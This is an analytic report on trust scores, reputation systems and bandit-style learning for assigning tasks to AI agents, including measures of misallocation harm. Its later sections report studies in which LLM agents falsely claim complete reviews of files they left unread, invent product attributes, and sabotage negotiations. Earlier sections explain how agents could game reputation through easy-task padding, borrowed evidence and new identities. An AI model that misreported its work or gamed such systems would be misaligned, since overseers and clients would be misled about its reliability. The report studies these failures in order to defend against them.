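Many systems also give old results less weight, which is sensible because a provider may have replaced the model behind an agent. But if the weight of past results falls by 10% each round, a failure keeps only 12% of its original weight after 20 rounds. An agent could therefore almost erase a consequential failure from its record by doing only trivial work for those 20 rounds, without showing any improvement at consequential tasks.

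### Standing built on easy work

If a reputation score ignores the stakes of each task, an agent can exploit it by doing small jobs well and cheating on large ones. This weakness is known as value imbalance. Suppose that in each cycle an agent completes 19 trivial tasks and fails at one consequential task. After five cycles, it has 95 successes, 5 failures and a score of 0.94, although it has failed at every consequential task.

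At the University of Waterloo's *AI seminar* in 2008, Reid Kerr pointed out that researchers often test reputation systems against simple agents that cheat at random, not against motivated attackers. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) examined attacks by motivated cheaters on systems for electronic marketplaces. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) summarises their work as showing that cheating agents can exploit multiple vulnerabilities in these systems.

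Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can exploit four established trust models indefinitely by alternating between good and bad behavior in a suitable cycle. No fixed cycle works indefinitely against another model, AER, so a reputation system can be designed to resist this attack.

An honest agent that is good at easy tasks and bad at hard ones will build the same record of many trivial successes and a few consequential failures.

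### Opinions from other agents

An allocator with little experience of an agent can ask others about it. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003 for file-sharing networks, combines the opinions of all participants and gives more weight to those who are themselves trusted. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others according to its experience with them. The system then repeats the following calculation until the scores stop changing:

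score of agent j = Σ (score of agent i × share of i's trust placed in j)

Suppose A divides its trust equally between B and C, B trusts only C, and C trusts only A. The scores settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The full method also gives extra weight to some participants the designers trust from the start.

EigenTrust scores can rank agents, but they are not success rates. They add up to 1, so they tend to fall as more agents join, even if nobody's work gets worse. So an allocator can't use them to calculate expected harm, but it could use the estimates of success that Ramchurn and colleagues collected from agents. EigenTrust also gives each agent one score for all tasks, so praise for easy work can help an agent get hard work.

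Opinions are also vulnerable to fake identities that vouch for each other. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, cite a proof that a reputation system cannot rule out profitable attacks of this kind if it treats all identities symmetrically. They argue that allocators don't need chains of opinion when a program can check the results, because a verified result is equally good evidence whoever passes it on.

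### A separate score for each skill

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how an overall score could send a consequential task to the wrong agent. A client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One candidate has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. The other has done 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, according to expert reviewers. The first candidate has the longer and better overall record, but most of that record is weak evidence of how well it can audit security.

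Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work an agent does. Each card would also record how recent the results are and how rigorously they were checked. Ten security audits that an agent had passed would count for less if only an automated scanner had verified them. The framework is untested, and its designers acknowledge that they can't yet measure how rigorous a check is.

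The cards would help the client pick the auditor over the debugger, but the auditor still fails about 15% of its audits. With $10 million at risk, the auditor may not be reliable enough for the task.

Xia and Wang studied when separate scores are worth having. They estimate an agent's skill at one type of task from its results at all types, with less weight on the less relevant ones:

estimate = Σ (weight × number of results × average result) / Σ (weight × number of results)

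When an agent is scored on a skill, its results at that skill have a weight of 1. If all other results have a weight of 0, the agent gets an independent score for each skill. If they also have a weight of 1, it gets a single global score. With a weight between 0 and 1, results at related skills count partly toward the score.

They first simulated 12 agents with four skills and measured how far the chosen agent's true ability fell short of the best agent's. Borrowing evidence from other skills helped most when agents differed widely, each had few results per skill, and ability at one skill predicted ability at another. With very different agents and one result per skill, it reduced the shortfall from 0.176 to 0.107. A global score was good enough when agents were similar, and independent scores for each skill were good enough when each agent had many results. When skills were unrelated, borrowing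 a fixed amount of evidence made the choice slightly worse.

Consequential tasks are often rare, so an allocator will have few relevant results and a strong reason to rely on an agent's record in other work. Whether it should depends on how well performance in that work carries over to the consequential task.

Xia and Wang then analysed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. The best agent overall succeeded at 48.8% of the tasks. Different agents did best on phone, payment and music tasks, and choosing the best agent for each app would have raised the success rate to 54.2%.

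However, Xia and Wang picked the best agents and measured their success on the same results, so the separate choices could not have done worse than the global one, and some of the gain may be luck. On a 0-to-1 scale of task scores, the gain was 0.041 with an average of 24 results per agent and app. It was between 0.059 and 0.089 when they split the same tasks by difficulty, which left 9 to 12 results, and only 0.010 on a harder set with about 48. They attribute the pattern mainly to how strongly the skills were correlated, but chance would also produce larger gains in smaller samples. Choosing the agents on one set of tasks and testing them on another would help show how much of the gain is luck.

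### How borrowed evidence becomes a weakness

Borrowing creates an opening for an agent that has never done the task in question. If all its results come from one other skill, the weight and the number of results appear above and below the line in the formula and cancel out:

estimate = (weight × number × average result) / (weight × number) = average result

One perfect result at taking notes therefore gives the agent a perfect estimate for phone tasks, however small the weight. Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld pool and assumed it could not do phone tasks. The allocator sent the agent every phone task, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. Verifying the agent's note-taking record would not have helped, because the record was genuine. An honest newcomer could cause the same misallocation by doing one easy job well.

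The contamination also affected the test of whether separate scores were worthwhile. Including the attacker's perfect average in the global comparison lowered the apparent value of separate scores from 0.19 to −0.06. An operator who trusted this figure would abandon them for the wrong reason.

Neither limiting the borrowed evidence nor weighting it by the measured correlation between skills stopped the attack. The correlation between note-taking and phone tasks was 0.86 in the honest agents' records, so the allocator had a statistical reason to borrow. Allowing borrowing only for agents with at least one result at the target skill did work. An attacker could meet this requirement by failing at one phone task, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking results to win the work. After two or more failures, 64 were not enough.

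The gate is a blunt remedy for consequential tasks. It gives an honest agent with hundreds of successful payments no credit the first time it faces a closely related kind of payment. It also does little about the agent with 97 trivial successes, which passes because it has three direct results. At a weight of 0.1, Xia and Wang's formula would rate that agent at 0.84.

Adding the beta system's starting assumption would make the formula's estimates more conservative. With a weight of 0.1, one perfect note-taking result would give an estimate of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and the agent would need 147 such results to overtake a rival rated at 0.94. Xia and Wang did not test this change. It would make the attack take more work but not stop it, since 147 easy tasks may still require little effort.

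### Penalties when nobody can check the work

Every score so far depends on knowing whether a task succeeded. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace where complaints are the only evidence of how a task went. In its simulation, language models write product listings and compete for buyers. Even when told to be honest, models under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the product attributes they added.

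Complaints are a poor guide to these lies because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints when a seller has a high reputation. Their rule, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = base penalty × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × complaint rate above 7.5%

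Reputation runs from 0 to 1. Honest sellers receive complaints from about 5% of buyers, so they normally incur no penalty. For the same excess of complaints, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a reputation of 1 as for a seller with a reputation of 0. The larger penalty makes up for the complaints that trusting buyers don't make.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP and 96% under the beta reputation system, which makes no allowance for mistaken complaints and lets a long clean record dilute recent complaints. CARP had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with each of the four models tested. The test favoured CARP, though, because its designers set the rule using the same assumptions about complaints that they built into the simulation.

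The penalty reduced the lying merchants' sales but hardly changed how much they lied. They became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a note after each drop in their score, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. With a version of the note that the merchants retained, the share of invented attributes fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A marketplace can impose a penalty, but it may not be able to add such a note to agents that other companies run.

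Lost sales may be a sufficient penalty when the goal is to allocate work. A penalty based on complaints also moves work away from honest sellers whose products are bad, because the marketplace doesn't need to know why buyers complained.

The allowance for mistaken complaints is a bigger problem when stakes are high. A dishonest seller can avoid punishment by keeping its complaint rate just below the threshold. Yang and colleagues estimate that this would cause little consumer harm in their base case (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), but that harm would reach 0.125 if mistaken complaints rose to 20%. An operator would want a much lower threshold for medicines than for T-shirts, but can't set it below the rate of mistaken complaints without punishing honest sellers. Complaints alone therefore can't control rare but severe failures, and they arrive after the harm.

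### When an agent can start again

A penalty is also less effective if the agent can return under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. An agent with a low reputation has an incentive to do this, according to Such. Under the beta system, an agent benefits whenever its score is below the newcomer's 0.5. The agent with a score of 0.40 on consequential tasks could raise it to 0.50 by registering again.

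*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that even an agent with an excellent reputation may want to abandon it. In each round of the model, the agent can work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money entrusted to it and start again with little or no reputation. A better and longer record brings in more business, which raises both the value of staying honest and the amount the agent can steal.

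When reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

share of the business it can steal > fee / (1 − discount factor)

Suppose the agent earns a 6% fee and can steal 70% of the business it handles, as in the baseline for Gatta and colleagues' numerical analysis. Suppose also that the discount factor, the value today of one unit earned in the next round, is 0.9, and that starting again under a new name costs 50 units. The table leaves out what the agent could earn under its new name.

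| Business per round | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 650 |

The agent stays honest while it is small and steals once it is large. If the discount factor were 0.95, honesty would be worth 120 at the small size and 1,200 at the large size, and reputation would keep the agent honest at both.

An allocator that always gives the largest tasks to the agent with the best reputation may therefore tempt that agent to steal. One remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it steals. With a deposit of 20% of its business, stealing at the larger size yields 450 instead of 650. If tying up the deposit costs the agent 2% of the deposit per round, honesty is worth 560, so the agent no longer gains by stealing.

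The penalty also depends on how much reputation the agent loses. Under the beta system, an agent with 980 successes and 20 failures scores 0.979, and one more failure lowers the score only to 0.978. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing an established agent to start over generally deters theft better than letting it keep its damaged record.

These results come from a theoretical model in which the agent calculates its best option exactly and every theft damages its record. When new identities are easy to create, high-stakes tasks can also go to an honest but weak agent, because an operator that relaunches it under a new name removes the evidence of its failures.

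### What to do with newcomers

An allocator that always picks the agent with the highest score may never learn how reliable a newcomer is. If an established agent scores 0.90, a newcomer with 0.50 gets no work, so its score stays at 0.50 even if it would succeed 99% of the time. But trying every newcomer on consequential work would expose the client to the worst of them.

Reputation is harder to use when agents can easily take on new identities. Suppose 100 new agents would fail 10% of the time, and 50 old agents relaunched under new names would fail 60% of the time. If the allocator can't tell them apart, it should expect an agent with a new name to fail about 27% of the time. The genuinely new agents then lose work because of other agents' failures.

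Chishti and colleagues suggest restricting newcomers to isolated test environments at first, asking them to complete demonstration tasks, or requiring a larger deposit. They leave the right balance to future research. A deposit, like a warranty, won't deter an agent that overestimates its own ability, and it favours newcomers with rich operators. Low-stakes trials raise the problem of relevance again, because success in them may not predict performance on high-stakes tasks.

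The allocator can also let a newcomer repeat consequential tasks that a trusted agent is already doing, and use only the trusted agent's results. The newcomer then builds a relevant record without being able to do harm. However, the work is done twice, and when the two results differ, someone has to find out which is right. If the task is an action, such as transferring money, the newcomer needs a realistic simulation to attempt it in. This extra effort is easiest to justify when many similar consequential tasks lie ahead.

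### Accurate trust that agents don't use

An accurate score helps only if it changes a decision. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that negotiated over a series of projects. Five parties negotiated five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One party's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents rated one another using either the beta system, a fixed set of criteria, or criteria of their own, and carried only these ratings into the next one.

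In the main setting, which had two agents that bargained hard and two that were more willing to settle, all three rating methods identified the saboteur in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But when agents received only the scores and a general definition of trust, none of the methods significantly increased the number of agreements.

Sarker and colleagues then told agents how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing deals and voting. The effect was clearest for Grok 4.1 Fast in a second setting with only one hard bargainer. The table shows Grok's results in that setting with the beta system and with the controls that had no informative scores.

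| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores without guidance | 35.5% |
| The same scores, with guidance added | 66.0% |
| Scores formed and used with guidance | 68.5% |
| Guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Guidance, with random scores | 55.5% |

Adding guidance to the same scores raised agreement by 30.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from using the scores better rather than forming better ones. Guidance with fixed or random scores did not significantly improve on having no scores. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the loss that comes from using available trust poorly. In the main setting, adding guidance to Grok's existing scores raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

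Many failed negotiations came close to success. An honest agent would reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and its vote and the saboteur's were together enough to block the deal. The honest agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

The study is only indirect evidence about allocators because it concerns voting rather than delegation. But its findings are consistent with the contract review in EAIR, where a registry of verified abilities often failed to get the task to the right reviewer. An orchestrator may likewise need explicit instructions to use an agent's record on consequential tasks, compare it with the minimum reliability the job requires, and leave the task undone if no agent qualifies.

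Such instructions may not work with every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most accurate ratings in the main setting, but guidance did not significantly change its agreements in either setting. When it cast the vote that blocked a deal, it ignored or set aside its trust scores 74% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

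## How the harm accumulates over repeated rounds

A single bad assignment may do no damage, because even an agent that fails 20% of the time usually succeeds. Over hundreds of rounds some damage becomes almost certain, and the total depends on whether the allocator learns from the results. Four processes can add to it:

- Repetition: the allocator makes the same bad assignment again and again, and each one adds the same expected excess harm.
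- Entrenchment: the results that reach the allocator make a bad choice look right, so more experience doesn't correct it.
- Compounding: agents pass errors along a chain, so the whole job fails more often than any one of them would.
- Irreversible loss: a failure destroys something that better assignments can't restore later.

An allocator can stop repeating a mistake through ordinary learning. Correcting an entrenched mistake requires better feedback, and keeping errors from compounding requires shorter chains of agents or better checks. The allocator can't undo irreversible losses, so it has to prevent them in advance.

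### Regret weighted by stakes

The standard model of learning from repeated choices is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the learner picks one option and sees only that option's result. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, define regret as the expected reward of always choosing the best option minus the expected reward of the options the learner chose. For delegation, the options are agents, and each choice counts in proportion to its stakes:

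regret = Σ stakes × (reliability of the best available delegate − reliability of the chosen delegate)

The sum covers all rounds and, with one task per round, equals the total excess harm. A lucky success after a bad assignment doesn't reduce the sum, because the formula uses reliabilities instead of actual results.

In a simple example, one agent succeeds at consequential tasks 95% of the time and another succeeds 80% of the time. A task with stakes of 100 arrives every tenth round, and the tasks in between are too trivial to matter. Each time the weaker agent gets the consequential task, the expected excess harm, or regret, is 100 × 0.15 = 15. An allocator that always uses the weaker agent therefore accumulates an expected regret of 1,500 over 1,000 rounds and 15,000 over 10,000. An allocator that tosses a coin for every task accumulates half as much, but its regret also grows in proportion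 to the number of rounds.

### How learning slows the growth

A common learning rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the agent with the highest plausible reliability, calculated as the agent's observed success rate plus a margin that shrinks as its results come in. An agent with few results has a larger margin, which makes it more likely to be picked, but if it does badly, the allocator uses it less and less.

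With prompt and accurate feedback, regret under such rules grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule that works well whichever agent is better can make regret grow more slowly than this in the long run. For these two agents, the weaker one must get roughly ln(n) / 0.14 of the first n consequential tasks, where 0.14 measures how easy it is to tell the agents apart by their results.

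| Consequential tasks | Rounds | Excess harm if the weaker agent does them all | Approximate minimum for a rule that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 494 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 741 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 988 |

Assigning ten times as many tasks causes ten times as much harm if the system doesn't learn, but adds only about 247 to the minimum harm if it does. Practical learning rules often do worse than this minimum, though their regret can still grow logarithmically with the number of tasks.

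### What it costs to find out

The simplest way to learn is to let the agents take turns and compare their results. Suppose the allocator wants a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of graded outcomes it needs from each agent:

7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.15² ≈ 73

The factor 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With one consequential task every ten rounds, the weaker agent's 73 tasks take 730 rounds and cause about 1,095 in excess harm. The better agent must also do 73 tasks, so the whole test lasts 1,460 rounds.

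This calculation assumes that each agent's reliability stays constant, that one result doesn't affect the next, and that the allocator immediately and correctly learns of every success and failure. It also assumes that the allocator waits until the test ends. Even then, one in five such tests would miss the difference.

An allocator can act sooner if it only has to choose an agent, without proving that the agent is better. After 20 tasks each, the better agent has the better record about 90% of the time, and the excess harm is only 300. Testing the agents on trivial tasks would cause even less harm. If their success rates were the same on tasks with stakes of 1 as on high-stakes tasks, the full test would cause excess harm of about 11 instead of 1,095 and take about 160 rounds. But success at trivial tasks may not carry over to consequential ones.

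### When experience makes the choice worse

An allocator could skip the test and always use the agent with the best record so far. Suppose it uses the beta score, which gives an untried agent 0.5, and starts with the weaker agent. It will switch only if that agent's failures at some point outnumber its successes. The chance of this is 25%, so 75% of the time the allocator never tries the better agent.

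This is one form of selective feedback, in which the allocator learns only from the agents it chose. Occasional random trials would reveal the better agent. But if the rate of trials never falls, the allocator keeps sending consequential tasks to the weaker agent, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

In another form of selective feedback, the allocator learns only of the failures that somebody noticed. Suppose the better agent succeeds 95% of the time and reports its own failures, while the weaker one fails 20% of the time and returns fluent wrong answers, so that only a quarter of its failures are noticed. The weaker agent then also appears to succeed 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 95% of the time. If only a fifth of its failures are noticed, it appears to succeed 96% of the time, so the allocator gives it the work and becomes more confident in the wrong ranking as more results come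 in.

Poor detection does less damage when it affects both agents equally. If the allocator notices half of each agent's failures, the agents appear to succeed 97.5% and 90% of the time. The ranking is still correct, but the test needs about 160 outcomes from each agent instead of 73.

### Late and missing results

Delay alone usually adds a limited amount of harm. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) summarises earlier findings that, when options have constant success rates, delay adds a term that depends on how many results are outstanding at once and doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For example, if every result takes 200 rounds to arrive, the allocator assigns about 20 more consequential tasks before it sees the last result of the test. If the agents keep taking turns, ten of those tasks go to the weaker one and add 150 to the excess harm.

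Early signs of how a task will turn out can reduce the harm from delayed results. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies recommendations whose final results take 60 days to arrive, and shows that the upper limit on regret falls when intermediate results are informative and stays the same when they aren't. An allocator that pools evidence from related skills is less able to avoid the harm. According to *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026), when the options share a set of unknown parameters, every learning rule must incur extra regret on the order of the longest delay.

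Results that go missing at random also only slow learning. If half of them disappear, the allocator needs twice as many tasks to complete the test, and the excess harm doubles to about 2,190. The problem is much worse if the chance that a result goes missing depends on the result itself. In a clinical trial, an example Mahrooghi and colleagues give, patients with severe side effects are more likely to drop out, which makes the treatment look better than it is. They prove that a learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if it ignores why results are missing. Information that helps explain the gaps, such as how long a user stayed on a web page, can sometimes correct the estimates.

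Sometimes the allocator can't tell from the reports which agent is better. Suppose it sees each of two agents succeed at 80% of its tasks and fail at 5%, and never learns the outcome of the other 15%. If all of one agent's unreported tasks succeeded and all of the other's failed, their true reliabilities are 95% and 80%. But the reports would look the same if those reliabilities were swapped. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, proves that in cases like this every learning rule has linear regret in at least one of the possible situations. The allocator would need other evidence, such as an audit of the unreported tasks.

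Han also simulated the opposite problem, in which failures always come to light but successes often don't. This can happen when clients complain about bad work and say nothing about good work. If an agent has reliability μ and the allocator hears about a share p of its successes,

apparent reliability = pμ / (1 − μ + pμ)

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed only 49% of the time if the allocator hears about every failure but only one success in twenty. The simulation used four programs that classify handwritten digits. When the simulation confirmed only 5% of the best program's correct answers, that program's apparent accuracy approached 66%, lower than that of the two worst programs.

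Han's remedy is to count every result as a success until a failure report arrives. When the simulation hid most or all of the two best programs' successes, this rule had 19% of the regret of random choice after 65,536 rounds, while a standard UCB rule that averaged the reports it received did worse than random choice. But when the reports accurately reflected each program's accuracy, the standard rule had 6% to 15% of the regret of random choice after 16,384 rounds, compared with about 40% for Han's rule. Han's rule would also be a mistake with agents that hide their failures, because it would count those failures as successes. An allocator therefore has to know which results tend to go missing before it can choose a rule.

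### False reports of completion

Delegates can distort the feedback themselves by reporting work they didn't do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve language models to review files for tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. The tasks were feasible, the files were short enough for each model to process at once, and no prompt encouraged deception. A program used the record of each run to list the files the agent had read, and a language model compared that list with the agent's final report.

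In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. This count is lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the user. The agent admitted that something was missing in only the remaining 152.

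An allocator that recorded a review as complete unless the agent admitted a gap would count 87% of runs as complete, but agents had read something from every file in only 32%. The allocator would also rank some models in the wrong order. GPT-5.6-luna would appear to complete 97% of its reviews and Claude Opus 5 only 75%, although Opus 5 covered every file more often, in 39% of runs compared with 22%. Opus 5 would get less work because it admitted its gaps more often.

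The false claims often hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but users could tell from their reports that the review was incomplete.

Dividing the work didn't make the reports much more reliable. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers required or prohibited sub-agents. Requiring sub-agents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was incomplete, agents still failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

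These rates apply to demanding reviews in five scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The study also had no allocator choosing among agents, so the effect on later assignments is an inference. It still suggests that, as a precaution, an allocator can have a program list the files an agent opened and base the agent's record on that list instead of the agent's own account.

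### Errors along a chain

Errors can also build up within a single round. In an example from Mittal, one agent extracts the obligations from a contract and passes the summary of its clauses to a second, which asks a third to resolve the cross-references. If each agent is right 85% of the time and their failures are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time (0.85³).

With stakes of 100, the chain has an expected harm of 38.6, compared with 15 for a single agent that could do the whole job with the same 85% reliability. If one such job came up every ten rounds, using the chain instead of the single agent would add about 2,360 units of expected harm over 1,000 rounds.

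The agents may share weaknesses, though. The chain is right 85% of the time if all three always fail on the same jobs, but only 55% of the time if no two ever fail on the same job. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain more reliable than the product of the agents' individual success rates, but they also make the agents worse at catching each other's mistakes.

Checking the work at every step slows the decline. If each check caught and corrected half the errors, the three-agent chain would be right about 79% of the time. Mittal simulates longer chains using assumed success rates. A chain of five agents that are each right 55% of the time succeeds about 5% of the time. If the agents are right about 92% of the time and checks catch half of their errors, the chain succeeds more than 80% of the time.

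Chains also make it harder to learn which agent is weak, because a bad final result doesn't show where the error began. Suppose the allocator is again comparing the 95% and 80% agents, but each works with two colleagues that succeed 85% of the time, and the allocator sees only the final result. The chains succeed about 69% and 58% of the time, so the test needs about 307 outcomes for each agent, instead of 73 when the agents are tested alone, and would cause about three times as much excess harm. Grading each step separately would avoid the extra outcomes and harm.

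### When an agent changes without notice

An allocator's choice of agent can be right at first and wrong later, because a provider may change the model behind the agent. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 950 consequential tasks and failed at 50, and the alternative is known to succeed 90% of the time. An update then lowers the first agent's reliability from 95% to 80%. Because the agent has a long record, its beta score falls slowly from about 0.95 and takes, on average, another 492 consequential tasks to drop below 0.90. With stakes of 100, each of these tasks has an excess harm of 10 relative to using the alternative, for a total of 4,920.

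The allocator could start a new record after each update if it knew when updates happened. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour but isn't publicly disclosed. The change may be to the model itself or to the software around it, such as a safety filter or the rule that decides which model answers a request. None of the nine model providers they examined published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one that had undergone the safety evaluations.

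All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented any that stay fixed to one version. Other names are aliases that move to newer models. From May 2024, DeepSeek served several successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat". Its changelog recorded at least some of these changes, but an allocator that filed every result under that name would still have mixed the records of different models.

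Allocators can look for changes themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words or word fragments, which shift when somebody changes the model or the software or hardware that runs it. They detected likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at the provider Chutes.

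Their method would cost about $0.14 a year for one service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a sensitive test that doesn't need access to the model's internals. A detected change is a reason to test the agent again before its next consequential task, since the change may not have made the agent worse. A gradual decline can be harder to catch because each version may still pass a pass-or-fail test.

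### A simulated market that corrected itself

Repeated rounds can also improve how tasks are allocated. *Holos* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026) describes a platform where agents compete for tasks. The platform ranks candidates by their fit for the task, their price, the user's constraints and a credit score based on past work. A separate evaluator grades each result out of ten. Successful work raises an agent's credit, and failures lower it.

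They tested this system on mock tasks with three types of agent. Excellent agents completed nearly every task, mediocre agents sometimes failed, and malicious agents finished every task but did extremely poor work. Over the last 20 of the simulation's 1,000 credit score updates, excellent agents received 87.5% of the tasks, mediocre agents 9.6% and malicious agents 2.9%.

The system also did not shut out newcomers. In another simulation, an excellent agent that joined halfway through soon received more work than the others, partly because every agent has a base level of credit. But learning took many tasks. In a test with a wider range of abilities, the correlation between ability and total earnings passed 0.99 after about 200 updates, or 20,000 tasks.

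If the final shares persisted, the total harm would still grow in proportion to the number of tasks, though more slowly. Suppose excellent agents fail 5% of the time, mediocre agents 20% and malicious agents always, and the same shares apply to tasks with stakes of 100. The average excess harm per task, compared with using only excellent agents, would be 0.096 × 15 + 0.029 × 95, or about 4.2. Malicious agents would cause about two-thirds of that excess while handling less than 3% of the tasks.

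The credit scores, like EigenTrust scores, were not success rates. Mediocre agents sometimes had lower credit than malicious ones because they received more tasks and so had more chances to fail.

The correction also depends on detecting poor work. Extremely poor work is easy to recognise, but a fluent contract summary that confuses the parties or a false claim to have read every file is harder to catch. The platform's evaluator is supposed to sample the files that agents produce and check their citations, which is safer than trusting the agents' own reports. If it still missed most of the weaker agents' failures, the same credit system would send those agents more work. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that agents could also inflate their credit through collusion or fake identities.

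### Losses that learning cannot undo

Regret never goes down, so when the allocator in the two-agent example identifies the better agent, its better assignments prevent further excess harm, but the 1,095 units from the test remain. For many tasks, this harm is acceptable in exchange for what the allocator learns, because the client can redo the work or recover the money.

In other settings, a single failure ends everything, for instance because an agent deletes the only copy of a database. The weaker agent has only a 33% chance of getting through five such tasks without a failure, and less than a one in ten million chance of getting through all 73 tasks in the test. Even the better agent has only a 36% chance of getting through 20. The allocator would almost certainly suffer the loss before it had enough results to tell the agents apart.

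Rules with low long-run regret are unsuitable for high-stakes tasks because they have to try every agent several times and never completely stop returning to the weaker ones. A rule can have low average regret over 10,000 rounds even if the database was lost in round 30.

The allocator therefore needs its evidence before it assigns the first irreversible task. This evidence can come from simulations, trials in which a person approves each action, or similar tasks with reversible results. The allocator can also sometimes make the loss reversible. If the database has a tested backup, a deletion that goes wrong takes a few hours to repair, and the allocator can learn from it without permanent loss.

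## How to measure misallocation

An operator who tracks only the share of tasks that succeed can easily miss misallocation. Suppose a system handles 95 routine tasks and 5 high-stakes ones. Failing all the routine tasks would cause 40 units of harm, and failing each high-stakes task would cause 12, for a total of 100. A strong agent fails at 5% of tasks and a weak agent at 20%. If the strong agent does everything, 95 tasks succeed on average and the expected harm is 5. If the weak agent does the five high-stakes tasks and the strong agent does the rest, 94.25 tasks succeed on average and the expected harm is 14.

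Expected harm nearly triples, but the success rate falls by less than one percentage point. This drop would be hard to notice in a batch of 100 tasks, because the number of successes typically varies by about two by chance.

A success rate also mixes bad assignments with tasks that no agent could have done. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), in which agents of different sizes compete for tasks, separates the two by comparing each choice with that of an oracle that knows how every agent would have performed. A task counts as "under-escalation" if the chosen agent fails and a larger one would have succeeded, and as "unavoidable" if every agent fails. Only under-escalation is a misallocation, since choosing a larger agent than necessary wastes money but doesn't make the task more likely to fail.

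### Three measures

The misrouted share is the share of tasks that went to a worse delegate than was available. The stakes-weighted share counts each of these tasks in proportion to its stakes. Total excess harm also takes into account how much worse the chosen delegate was:

total excess harm = Σ stakes × (failure rate of the chosen delegate − failure rate of the delegate in the best available assignment)

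| Measure | Result for the 100 tasks | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted share | 5% | Which delegates were available for each task, and which was most reliable at it |
| Stakes-weighted share | 60% | The same data, plus the stakes of each task |
| Total excess harm | 9 units | The stakes of each task, and the failure rates of the chosen delegate and the best available one |

The misrouted share is the easiest to calculate because it needs only a ranking of the delegates. The stakes-weighted share shows that the five misrouted tasks carried most of the possible harm, but it can make a small mistake look large. If the weak agent failed 6% of the time instead of 20%, the stakes-weighted share would still be 60%, while the excess harm would be only 0.6.

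All three measures must account for which agents were available. In the earlier example with three tasks and three agents, each agent could do only one task. Even the best assignment gave two tasks to agents other than the most reliable one, so counting every such task as misrouted would give a misrouting rate of two-thirds. Evaluators should instead compare each task's delegate with the one it would have had in the best overall assignment. The orchestrator also counts as an available agent, so *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, measures both how often a main agent fails to use a sub-agent it needs and how often it uses one unnecessarily.

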